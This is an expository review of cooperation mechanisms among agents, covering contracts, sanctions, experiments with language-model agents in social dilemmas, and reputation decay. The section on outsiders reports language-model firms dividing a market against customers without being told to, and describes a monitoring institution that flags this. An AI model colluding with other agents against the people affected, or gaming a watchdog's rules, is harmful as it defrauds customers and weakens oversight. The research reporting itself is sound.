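A contract may divide the gains very unequally. Suppose A can make B a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A could add a clause requiring B to transfer 0.9 points to A whenever both cooperate. B would then get 1.1 from mutual cooperation, which is still better than the 1 it gets without a contract, and A would get 2.9.

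Someone must also verify what each agent did and make sure that defectors pay. If the contract's enforcer can prove only half of all defections, the payment has to exceed 2 points, as a sanction would. A payment makes up for a defection only if both sides value what is paid. A routing agent that misses a delivery because its partner withheld traffic data may be unable to use the payment to regain its customer's goodwill.

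### Limits of an institution on its own

An enforcer usually sees less than the agents it oversees. Vilela Mendes notes that central authorities strong enough to punish without fear of retaliation are sometimes quite poor at monitoring, especially of everyday conduct. Those who deal directly with an agent are better placed to notice that it isn't doing its share, but they may be unable to act. In Vilela Mendes's simulations, neighbours could punish a shirker only if two of them knew each other and agreed. When random links replaced local ones, a shirker's neighbours were less likely to know each other, and punishers were more likely to die out, even though the average number of neighbours stayed the same. A marketplace that pairs agents at random would have the same difficulty. Its operator could ask agents to report defections, but would then have to deal with false reports.

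The enforcer can also punish the innocent. If it wrongly sanctions a cooperator with probability e, cooperating is the better choice only if

(p − e)S > 1.

With p = 1/2 and e = 0.1, the sanction must be above 2.5 instead of 2, and an honest agent loses at least 0.25 points per round on average. With e = 0.3, the sanction must be above 5, and an honest agent loses at least 1.5 points per round, so it earns at most 0.5, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection with no institution. In general, if nobody receives the fines, sanctions can improve on mutual defection only if the enforcer punishes cooperators less than half as often as it punishes defectors. Returning the fines to the agents in equal shares would reduce honest agents' losses.

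An enforcer with enough power to stop defection may use it for its own benefit. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre extended their model with authorities that monitored others but produced nothing. As the population grew, peer punishment became less effective and the group headed for collapse. Authorities prevented this when they were limited to 20% of the population. Because there was then almost no shirking left to punish, they shared in what the others produced and gave up hardly anything themselves. Without the limit, the authorities multiplied until the group collapsed. Much the same happened when their number stayed limited but their share of the output could grow.

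The freedom to leave limits how much a captured enforcer can take. In the standard game, agents that can leave and defect on each other elsewhere for 1 point a round will accept a fee of at most 1 point. If they can't leave, the enforcer can charge more.

But if honest agents can leave, so can defectors that owe a fine, and the enforcer may have no sanction except exclusion. At δ = 0.8, an agent expects four more rounds. If it would earn 2 points per round by staying and 1 elsewhere, it loses 4 points by being excluded. With a one-half chance of detection, it expects to lose 2 points by defecting once, which is enough to deter it. If it could also earn 2 points per round on a rival platform, or return under a new name, it would lose nothing by being excluded. A deposit like the one proposed for agent registries would still deter it if the deposit were above 2 points, but agents would have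 to trust the enforcer to return the deposit.

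## Do institutions work among language-model agents?

A sanction, mediator or contract can make cooperation the more profitable choice, but a language model still has to identify that choice and make it. In the broadest test, Tewolde and colleagues put the same six models through four social dilemmas, first with no added mechanism and then with repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract. Earlier studies had each tried one mechanism in one or two games, so their results were hard to compare.

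### The same models under different mechanisms

The models date from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. Besides the standard game, they played:

- A public goods game. Three agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Each agent ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
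- The traveller's dilemma. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so the price falls to 2.
- A trust game. An investor decides how much to entrust to a partner whose business will quadruple it, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A partner that keeps everything can get 20.

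Under repetition, the same agents kept meeting, with δ = 0.8. Under reputation, partners changed at random every round. One version showed an agent its partner's recent rounds, and a fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a design, all of them voted on the proposals, and the winning design applied. A contract also needed every player's signature.

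Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation, although the full proof for reputation needs the longer records. If every player prefers an outcome, such as everyone cooperating, to some equilibrium of the original game, then each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and reputation, another round must also be likely enough. The proofs all use a version of grim trigger, in which players respond to any deviation by returning to the original equilibrium. With a mediator or a contract, a refusal to delegate or sign triggers this return.

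The experiments tested a weaker case, because agents saw only the last three rounds. With histories that short, the proof for repetition and reputation establishes only a Nash equilibrium, so cooperation may depend on a threat that agents would have no incentive to carry out.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

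| | Standard game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
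| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The results varied a lot between games. Repetition did nearly as well as a contract in the standard game and better in the trust game. Most of the contracts' lead in the averages comes from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

### Why the theory doesn't predict the gap

If every group had found the cooperative equilibrium, every row except the first would show 1. The theorem establishes only that this equilibrium exists, so it gives no reason to expect one mechanism to do better than another.

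The strength of the incentives doesn't explain the differences either. Under grim trigger at δ = 0.8, a defector in the standard game gains 1 point and then expects to lose 4. In the traveller's dilemma, an agent that undercuts a partner asking for 5 gains 1 point, but the price then falls to 2 and the agent loses 12. In the trust game, a partner that keeps everything gains 10 and loses 24. Relative to the gain, the penalty is largest in the traveller's dilemma and smallest in the trust game, yet the models cooperated far more in the trust game. This may be partly because only one of the two players in the trust game can gain by betraying the other.

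A likelier explanation is how much the agents have to guess about each other. Once all players have signed a good contract, cooperating is each player's best choice in the current round, whatever the others do. Most of the models could write such a contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that contributing was never worse than holding back, and in the standard game 81% ensured that cooperating was never worse than defecting. A group also needs only one good proposal, because its members can vote down the rest.

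Mediators were a little harder to use, because an agent had to recognize that delegating was safe. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with a mediator, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86. This accounts for most of the difference between mediators and contracts.

In a repeated game, cooperating makes sense only if the partner is likely to cooperate in return. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before they had seen how the others would play. This problem grows with group size. If each agent independently cooperates in the first round with a probability of 0.8, everyone cooperates 64% of the time in a pair but only 51% of the time in a group of three.

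Reputation requires the most guesswork, because the next partner is a stranger that must interpret the agent's record correctly. Under reputation, uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions, and reciprocity never appeared. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. As with image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector by defecting then looks like a defector itself.

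Cooperation was slightly lower with the fuller records, although they should have solved this problem by letting an agent check whether a partner's defection was justified. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that either the extra information or the way they presented it did more harm than good. The prompt laid out each partner's past as a tree of nested match results, which an agent had to trace back to work out who had wronged whom. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents instead read plain messages that praised or criticised a donor, and most models cooperated at high rates. Those groups also consisted of copies of one model, whereas the populations in Tewolde and colleagues' study were mixed. That study used only one wording for each version of reputation, so the low scores may reflect that wording more than reputation in general.

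Another sign that the models weren't calculating what a good reputation was worth is that payoffs fell as δ rose. A higher δ makes the game likely to last longer, which should lead a self-interested agent to cooperate more. In the standard game, where agents saw only their partner's own record, the average payoff was 1.54 points at δ = 0.7, 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9.

Agents with a mediator or a contract also had the advantage of agreeing on a plan before they played, by making proposals and voting. Agents in repeated games had to infer each other's plans from their moves. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the contract itself. The gap might shrink if agents in repeated games could first vote on a strategy such as tit-for-tat.

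### What selection changes

Users tend to drop agents that earn little. To imitate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let each model's share grow or shrink with its payoffs over 1,000 steps. Without any mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it reached 1.00.

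Selection had this effect because unreliable models did badly once the agents they could exploit had gone. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but dropped to second-lowest as the other models' shares of the population changed.

The gap between repetition and contracts therefore nearly disappears if users can switch to better models. The researchers couldn't apply this method to reputation, where partners keep changing, because it needs a fixed payoff for each pairing. Selection was also limited to the six starting models. On an open platform, somebody could introduce an agent built to exploit the survivors. The researchers leave purpose-built agents to future work.

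Payoffs can also be very unequal even when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, the average payoff was 1.44 points, close to the maximum of 1.5. But Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Claude was "overly nice", in the researchers' words, and ended up paying others. Its result varied widely between runs, though, and each combination of models played only three times. Averages over many combinations are much more reliable than the result for one model in one game.

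### Choosing a group that punishes

Peer punishment, unlike a mediator or a contract, requires an agent to give up points to punish another, so it tests whether models will do this to enforce a rule when they could leave the job to others. GovSim (2024), an early simulation of a shared resource, did not let agents punish each other this way, and smaller models in it used up the resource.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. As in the original, each player received 20 tokens per round, and members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to take 3 from another member or give it 1. Each group's contributions grew by 60% and were shared equally among its members. Each player earned 52 tokens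 a round if all contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| | Average contribution | Choices of sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
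| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the four ordinary models. In their explanations, agents whose cooperation grew over time appealed to the common good far more often than agents whose cooperation collapsed. The latter were more likely to cite the Nash equilibrium or the benefits of free-riding.

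The experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doesn't establish that reasoning itself makes models selfish, because its prompt never told the agents what to aim for. A model that contributed may simply have assumed that it was meant to help the group. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, those without reasoning defected in one-shot games as well. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in their one-shot public goods game, but it always contributed more than a quarter of its tokens in the earlier experiment. Tewolde and colleagues also used newer models, and they speculate that even those that don't reason may have learned from reasoning models' text.

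It is just as uncertain whether the sanctions caused the cooperation. Models that chose the sanctioning group tended to contribute more, but a model already inclined to cooperate might do both. The main experiment had no condition without sanctions, so it can't show how they affected contributions. Joining the sanctioning group didn't guarantee high contributions, since o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose it but contributed only about half its tokens.

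All the models gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. Motivating a group that already cooperates takes more tokens with rewards than with punishments. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets back only 1.6 × 20/7 = 4.6 of them, a net loss of 15.4. To make up for this, the other six would each have to give it about 3 tokens, and do the same for every other contributor. A lone free-rider would lose 18 tokens if each of the others spent one token on punishing it.

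Rewards don't destroy any tokens, because the recipient gets everything the giver spends, but each punishment removes 4 tokens in total. This seems to have hurt o3-mini with high reasoning. Its agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have earned them about 47.5 each per round. They earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round. The results for this model come from a single run, as do those for o1-preview, whereas the other models each had five runs.

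### When punishment doesn't help

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, offers a more direct comparison. It reuses the public goods game of Herrmann and colleagues, in which players can contribute up to 20 tokens per round. The agents played either with or without the option to punish, and couldn't choose a group or give rewards. All of them ran on versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and a rough measure of its size).

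In the human data Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the final-round contribution from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Among the agents, the contribution fell slightly with punishment at every size. The last column of the table shows how many more tokens of punishment players received for each extra token they contributed, so a positive number means the agents punished generous players more.

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
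| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Without punishment, the agents contributed much more than people did, which left them less room to improve. This could matter for the 7-billion model, which already contributed 15.6 tokens. But the 32-billion model contributed only 8.0 and could have given 12 more, and its contributions still didn't rise when punishment was added.

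Badly aimed punishment is a more plausible explanation, though it can't be the whole explanation either. Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, which gave players a reason to contribute less. But contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished both about equally. The 32-billion-parameter model aimed its punishment at low contributors, as people usually do, and gained nothing from it.

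Revenge doesn't explain why the agents punished high contributors, though it was the likely motive among Herrmann's students. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models also punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

The word used for the sanction also affected how much the models contributed. The figures above come from a prompt that called it a "deduction". Teo also tried "fee", "points" and "punishment" on four of the models, with the same payoffs. Contributions were lower than without the sanction in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and word, so the direction of the effect was fairly consistent, but its size varied with the wording. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9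 when it said "points", a larger difference than the effect of introducing the sanction.

Teo concludes that contributions fell because of the sanction's cost, not the connotations of its name. The test doesn't establish this, because it compares different names for the same sanction and never varies the cost. Agents may also have contributed less because the longer instructions changed how they understood the task.

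The explanation that best fits the results is that the agents learned little from one round to the next. A player that hardly adjusts to what others do won't adjust much to their sanctions either. Without punishment, people contribute less as they find out that others are free-riding, but the contributions of Teo's agents stayed flat or rose. The 32-billion model usually contributed the same amount even when told explicitly that it was the final round.

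When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the other players would contribute, it gave about half a token more for each extra token of theirs, which is close to how people behave. The model could respond to a plainly stated fact about the group, but it apparently didn't draw the same kind of conclusion from its own history.

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models cooperated in a sanctioning group that seldom used punishment, and Teo found that adding punishment didn't make less cooperative models contribute. Punishment didn't produce high contributions in either study. The studies also used different models, so we can't infer from a small Qwen model's failure to respond to sanctions how Llama 3.3 70B or a more recent model would respond. Testing the same models with rewards alone, punishments alone or neither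 would help to separate the effects of the incentives from differences between the models.

The comparison with people has two further limits. Herrmann's results from Muscat, Riyadh and Athens show that the rise of 12 tokens isn't universal. Also, when Teo's software couldn't find a number in a reply, it recorded zero punishment, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than the data show.

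### When cooperation harms outsiders

So far, more cooperation has meant a better result for everyone in the game, but it may harm people outside it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an institution could stop language models from cooperating against their customers.

The study used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms can make the same two goods, and each makes a different one more cheaply. The firms can compete in both goods or divide the market, with each making only its cheaper good.

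The payoffs closely resemble those of the standard game. In the market on which the experiment is based, a good's price is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make its better good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms compete, the price of each good is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its better good, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. A firm that breaks the arrangement by also selling 20 units of the other's good earns 2,000, while its rival's profit drops to 1,200.

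For the firms, dividing the market is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The grim-trigger condition gives

δ ≥ (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36,

so this arrangement is easier to sustain than cooperation in the standard game, which needs δ of at least 1/2. The firms gain about 711 between them, but their customers lose about 889, because they buy less and pay more for it.

In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, pairs of language models told to seek profit divided the market between them without anyone suggesting it, even though they couldn't communicate. They had only the market's recent history and their own notes from earlier rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their study on this experiment.

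The new experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts included a written set of rules that prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, an institution enforced its rules through what the researchers call a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. It worked as follows:

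- After each round, a program checked public data on output, prices and market shares for signs that the firms had divided the market.
- If it found enough evidence, a second program moved the firm one step along a fixed sequence, from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension.
- Warnings and suspensions expired after a time. A fined firm could return to good standing through clean conduct or by earning credits.
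- Each firm received a notice of its status, the penalties it faced and how to recover.

The second program could apply only penalties on the public list, and it recorded each one in a log that nobody could edit. It never changed a firm's production decisions, so a firm could keep colluding if it accepted the penalties.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised in one good and how much one firm dominated each good. They tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs per condition. Without rules, the average grade was 3.1 and half the runs showed severe collusion. With the governance graph, the average fell to 1.8 and the share of runs with severe collusion fell to 5.6%. The written prohibition alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

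By contrast, a one-sentence reminder in the experiment by Jung and colleagues made a model much better at distinguishing generous partners from exploitative ones. The reminder explained how to earn more over the whole game, whereas the prohibition required firms to give up profit and carried no penalty. A written rule may therefore work better when it agrees with an agent's goal than when it opposes it.

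It is less clear how much the fines contributed, because firms also received a new notice each round under the governance graph, while the prohibition stayed the same throughout. A firm reminded every round that it is being watched may behave differently even if the fines are trivial. Sending the same notices without collecting fines would show how much of the effect depends on the money.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use much the same deterrence condition as for other sanctions, counting one round's extra profit from collusion as the gain. In the example above, that profit is about 356 per firm, so with a one-half chance of enforcement the sanction would have to be about 711. But if firms collude for five rounds before the institution acts, each has gained 1,778, and the sanction would have to be five times as large to remove the whole gain.

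The grades also measure how firms divide the market rather than how much customers are harmed. In Lin's experiment, firms often produced more than a monopolist would, with output of roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If two firms did this, each specializing in a different good, total output of each good would be 85 and the price 57.5. That is lower than the price of 63 under ordinary competition, yet it would still be graded as severe collusion. A fall in the average grade is therefore good evidence that firms divided the market less, but it doesn't prove that customers paid less.

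An institution with this kind of detector might penalise firms for specialising in what they do best. The researchers reduce that risk by comparing each market with the same market under ordinary competition, where firms already specialise to some extent. They can do this because they know every firm's costs, which a real platform usually wouldn't.

The theorem of Tewolde and colleagues covers any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Both firms prefer a divided market to competition, so repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support a cartel. If the two firms could propose a contract and vote on it, as agents did in that experiment, they could agree that either firm must pay the other 300 points for entering its market. A firm that broke the agreement would then earn 1,700 points instead of 2,000. Keeping to it would earn 1,800, so both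 firms would have good reason to sign. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude.

The same could happen on a delivery platform. Two routing agents could contract to share traffic data, which would help their customers, or to stay out of each other's districts and charge more. Both arrangements would look like successful cooperation to an operator that checks only whether the agents keep their agreements. The operator would have to measure the effects on prices and service to tell them apart, and customers would need some say in which contracts it enforces.

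## When does forgetting help cooperation, and when does it invite exploitation?

Reputations and institutions both rely on records of past conduct, and some entries in any long record will be wrong or out of date. Agents that keep acting on such entries punish partners that never meant to defect or have since reformed, but agents that disregard records too readily let defectors go unpunished. Agents can forget old offences by considering only recent conduct, gradually giving older entries less weight, or deleting entries after a fixed term. They can also remember an offence but forgive it, as agents in Clark and colleagues' model do with the first few marks against a partner.

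### Forgiving mistakes

Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, yet one mistake can affect play indefinitely. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in the standard game and cooperate until A defects by mistake in round 10.

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
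| Points (A, B) | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

After one mistake, each agent keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 1.5 points a round instead of 2. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate then defects by accident, both copy a defection and earn 1 point each a round from then on. If 1 in 100 cooperative moves goes wrong, this second mistake comes about 100 rounds after the first on average.

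The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one way to repair tit-for-tat, called tit-for-two-tats. It retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated mistakes. But a partner can exploit this by defecting every other round, which earns the partner an average of 2.5 points per round and leaves the agent playing tit-for-two-tats with an average of 1.

Generous tit-for-tat avoids being this predictable by forgiving at random. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it also cooperates after a defection with probability q. Suppose an agent considers defecting once on a generous partner. It gains 1 point now. If there is another round, the partner withholds cooperation with probability 1 − q, which lowers the agent's score by 2 points. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if 2δ(1 − q) > 1, or

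q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) gives the limit on forgiveness as q < 1 − c/(δb), where q is the chance of forgiving a defection and δ is the chance of another round. The limit comes from earlier work by Nowak and Sigmund, among others. In the standard game, a generous agent can forgive up to half of all defections if another round is almost certain, and up to 37.5% if δ = 0.8.

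Within that limit, forgiving more often reduces the loss from mistakes but increases the gain from defecting. When only one agent defects in a round, the pair earns 3 points instead of 4. After a mistake, each further round of retaliation happens with probability 1 − q, so the pair loses 1/q points on average before it returns to cooperation. For a long game, the table compares this loss with the outcome against a partner that always defects.

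| Chance of forgiving (q) | Points a pair loses per mistake | Average score of a permanent defector | Generous agent's average score against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) shows that two agents return to mutual cooperation from any starting point if both sometimes forgive and neither lets its partner average a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives. Neither grim trigger nor tit-for-tat guarantees this. The paper also warns that a partner's apparent error may be a ploy.

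Generosity can also emerge without anyone designing it. Nowak and Sigmund let 100 strategies compete, all of which reacted only to a partner's last move. Strategies close to permanent defection spread first, then near-copies of tit-for-tat, and finally a generous version of tit-for-tat replaced everything else. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, analysed a simplified version with only those three types and found that the mixtures that can persist depend on how generous the generous agents are.

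However, a generous population may not last. In the simulations by Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, when all agents cooperate, they have few defections to punish, so nothing stops their generosity from drifting upwards. Once it passes the limit, defectors can return.

Evolved strategies can also handle only so much noise. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), populations stopped reaching efficient outcomes in some games when the minimum error rate rose to around 1%. But in *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games*, Eriksson and Lindgren drew new random payoffs for every round and found that mistakes pushed evolution towards more cooperative strategies.

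### Letting old conduct decay

A platform can build forgetting into the scores it publishes. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score based on r good ratings and s bad ones:

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The formula estimates the probability that an agent's next action will be good. A newcomer starts at 1/2, and an agent with seven good ratings and one bad one has 8/10. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that this kind of model assumes the probability never changes, so a rating from years ago counts as much as yesterday's.

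Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. When a new rating arrives, the system multiplies both r and s by λ and then adds 1 to whichever count the rating belongs to. With λ = 1 all ratings keep their full weight, and with λ = 0 only the latest rating counts. Storj Labs (2022) uses this method in its code to rate the computers in a storage network.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and agents trust only partners that score at least 0.7. An agent that has cooperated for a long time has an r close to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Its score is 11/12, or about 0.92, and further cooperation can't raise it. The table shows what happens if it then starts defecting. The last column is for an agent that has cooperated 100 times under a system without decay.

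| Defections in a row | r | s | Score with decay | Score without decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

With decay, the agent loses trust at its third defection, after taking 6 points from partners that trusted it. Without decay, it loses trust only at its 43rd defection, when its score falls to 101/145, and by then it has taken 86 points.

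Jøsang and Ismail also considered an agent with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without decay, its score is 0.5, the same as a newcomer's, although it has just defected 25 times in a row. With decay at λ = 0.9, the score is about 0.14.

However, decay erases bad conduct as quickly as good conduct. The agent in the table needs to cooperate only once after its third defection to get back above 0.7. Even an agent that has never done anything but defect can regain trust with 13 cooperative moves. Without decay, an agent with 100 defections and no other history would need 235. (Taking a new name would be quicker still, since a newcomer reaches 0.7 after cooperating twice.)

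An agent can exploit this by cooperating for four rounds, defecting in the fifth and repeating the cycle. Its score stays between 0.71 and 0.78, so partners always trust it. It averages 2.2 points a round, while its partners average 1.6 against it.

Removing the decay wouldn't stop this cheat, because a threshold of 0.7 would then tolerate three defections in every ten rounds. But it would leave better evidence of the cheating. After 1,000 rounds, the full record would show 200 defections, while an honest agent with a 1% error rate would make about 10. With decay, r and s never add up to more than 10, which is too few ratings to distinguish a steady cheat from an honest agent that has been unlucky.

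The platform could raise the threshold to 0.8. The cheat could then defect only once in twelve rounds, but an honest agent would lose trust if it made two mistakes within eight rounds of each other.

Cheats can also save their defections for the most valuable deals. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from larger transactions, so that sellers can't build a reputation on trivial ones.

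A reputation system therefore needs testing against an opponent that plans around its rules. Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed measures for this, based on how a system responds to a strategic agent that maximises its own gain.

### How many rounds should an agent see?

A window is a cruder form of decay, in which the last few rounds count fully and earlier ones not at all. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested windows of different lengths on 368 university students, who played the standard game for points.

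The students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, with a random partner each time. Before each choice, a student saw what they and their current partner had done in their last few meetings. The number of meetings shown ranged from zero to four, depending on the session. Since partners changed constantly and had no visible names, students could hardly use their own memories to recall earlier meetings.

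In every session, about half of the choices were cooperative at first. Cooperation then fell to about 10% when no history was visible, but ended above 50% when any was. It was highest, at about 60%, with two meetings visible, which was significantly higher than with none or four. Having some history made much more difference than whether that history was short or slightly longer.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer history of mutual cooperation made students less likely to defect. In the model fitted to the results, the chance of defecting after seeing only cooperation is 30% with one meeting visible, 9% with two and about 1% with four. But a longer window also keeps a defection visible for longer, and students reacted more strongly to defections than to cooperation. If a partner cooperated in half of the visible meetings, the modelled chance of cooperating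 is 80% with two meetings visible and 76% with four.

Students also found it harder to restart cooperation after a run of mutual defection when they could see more of that run. When only the latest meeting was visible, a single cooperative move replaced everything the partner knew about a student's past play.

The experiment didn't test how well a short window protects against deliberate exploitation. Most students cooperated with partners that had mostly cooperated, and nobody introduced a player that timed its defections to fall outside the window. A platform with such players might need a longer window.

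A longer memory window can also help when an exploited agent loses a lot. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated agents that used two rounds of history could resolve games with extreme payoffs, including prisoner's dilemmas where each player gains 1 from mutual cooperation and an exploited player loses 40.

### Which partners to forget

An agent that deals with many others may not have room to remember them all. Cinar and Bingol (2019), in *Getting recommendation is not always better*, simulated 50 agents that cooperated 90% of the time and 50 that defected 90% of the time. Each agent refused to play with any agent it remembered as a defector and played with all others, including strangers. When its memory was full, it made room for a new partner by forgetting cooperators first, defectors first or an agent chosen at random.

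Forgetting cooperators first worked best. With this method, cooperators earned more than defectors once agents could remember about 30% of the population, compared with more than half for the other two methods. Agents played with strangers anyway, so forgetting a cooperator usually changed nothing, whereas forgetting a defector let it exploit them again. If agents refused strangers by default, as they might where agents can easily take new names, remembering cooperators would matter more.

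Asking others for advice didn't always make up for a small memory. Agents that averaged the recommendations they received came out ahead when they could remember about 25% of the population, slightly less than agents that relied on themselves needed. But when agents could remember about 20%, cooperators that asked for recommendations did worse than those that didn't.

Evolution may remove this protection. *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Cetin and Bingol, 2018) used a similar model but let agents inherit their memory size and their tendency to defect. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, memory shrank over the generations and defectors then took over. Agents with large memories refused more games and scored nothing for each refusal. A defector that avoided another defector gave up 1 point each time, and a cooperator sometimes avoided a usually cooperative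 partner that had defected early on by chance.

When Cetin and Bingol changed the payoffs so that an agent lost points whenever its partner defected, remembering defectors helped agents more than missing games with them hurt. Memory then grew and protected cooperation, although defection won again when the losses were extreme. The standard game has no negative payoffs, so agents in this model would have the same reason to lose their memories.

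### Remembering payoffs

Other evidence seems to favour longer memories without qualification. In simulations by Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, agents sometimes compared their payoff with another agent's and tended to copy its strategy if it was doing better. In one version they compared average payoffs over all their games, and in the other they compared only their payoffs from the last round. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

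| Benefit relative to cost (b/c) | Comparing average payoffs | Comparing only the last payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 52% | 37% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% |

Agents that compare only the last payoff can easily copy a defector that usually does badly. If a generous partner has just forgiven the defector, it earned b in that round, which is more than the b − c that cooperators earn. To prevent this copying, generous agents must punish defectors more than half the time, however large b is. By contrast, agents that compare average payoffs can forgive up to 90% of defections when b/c is 10 and the game is long.

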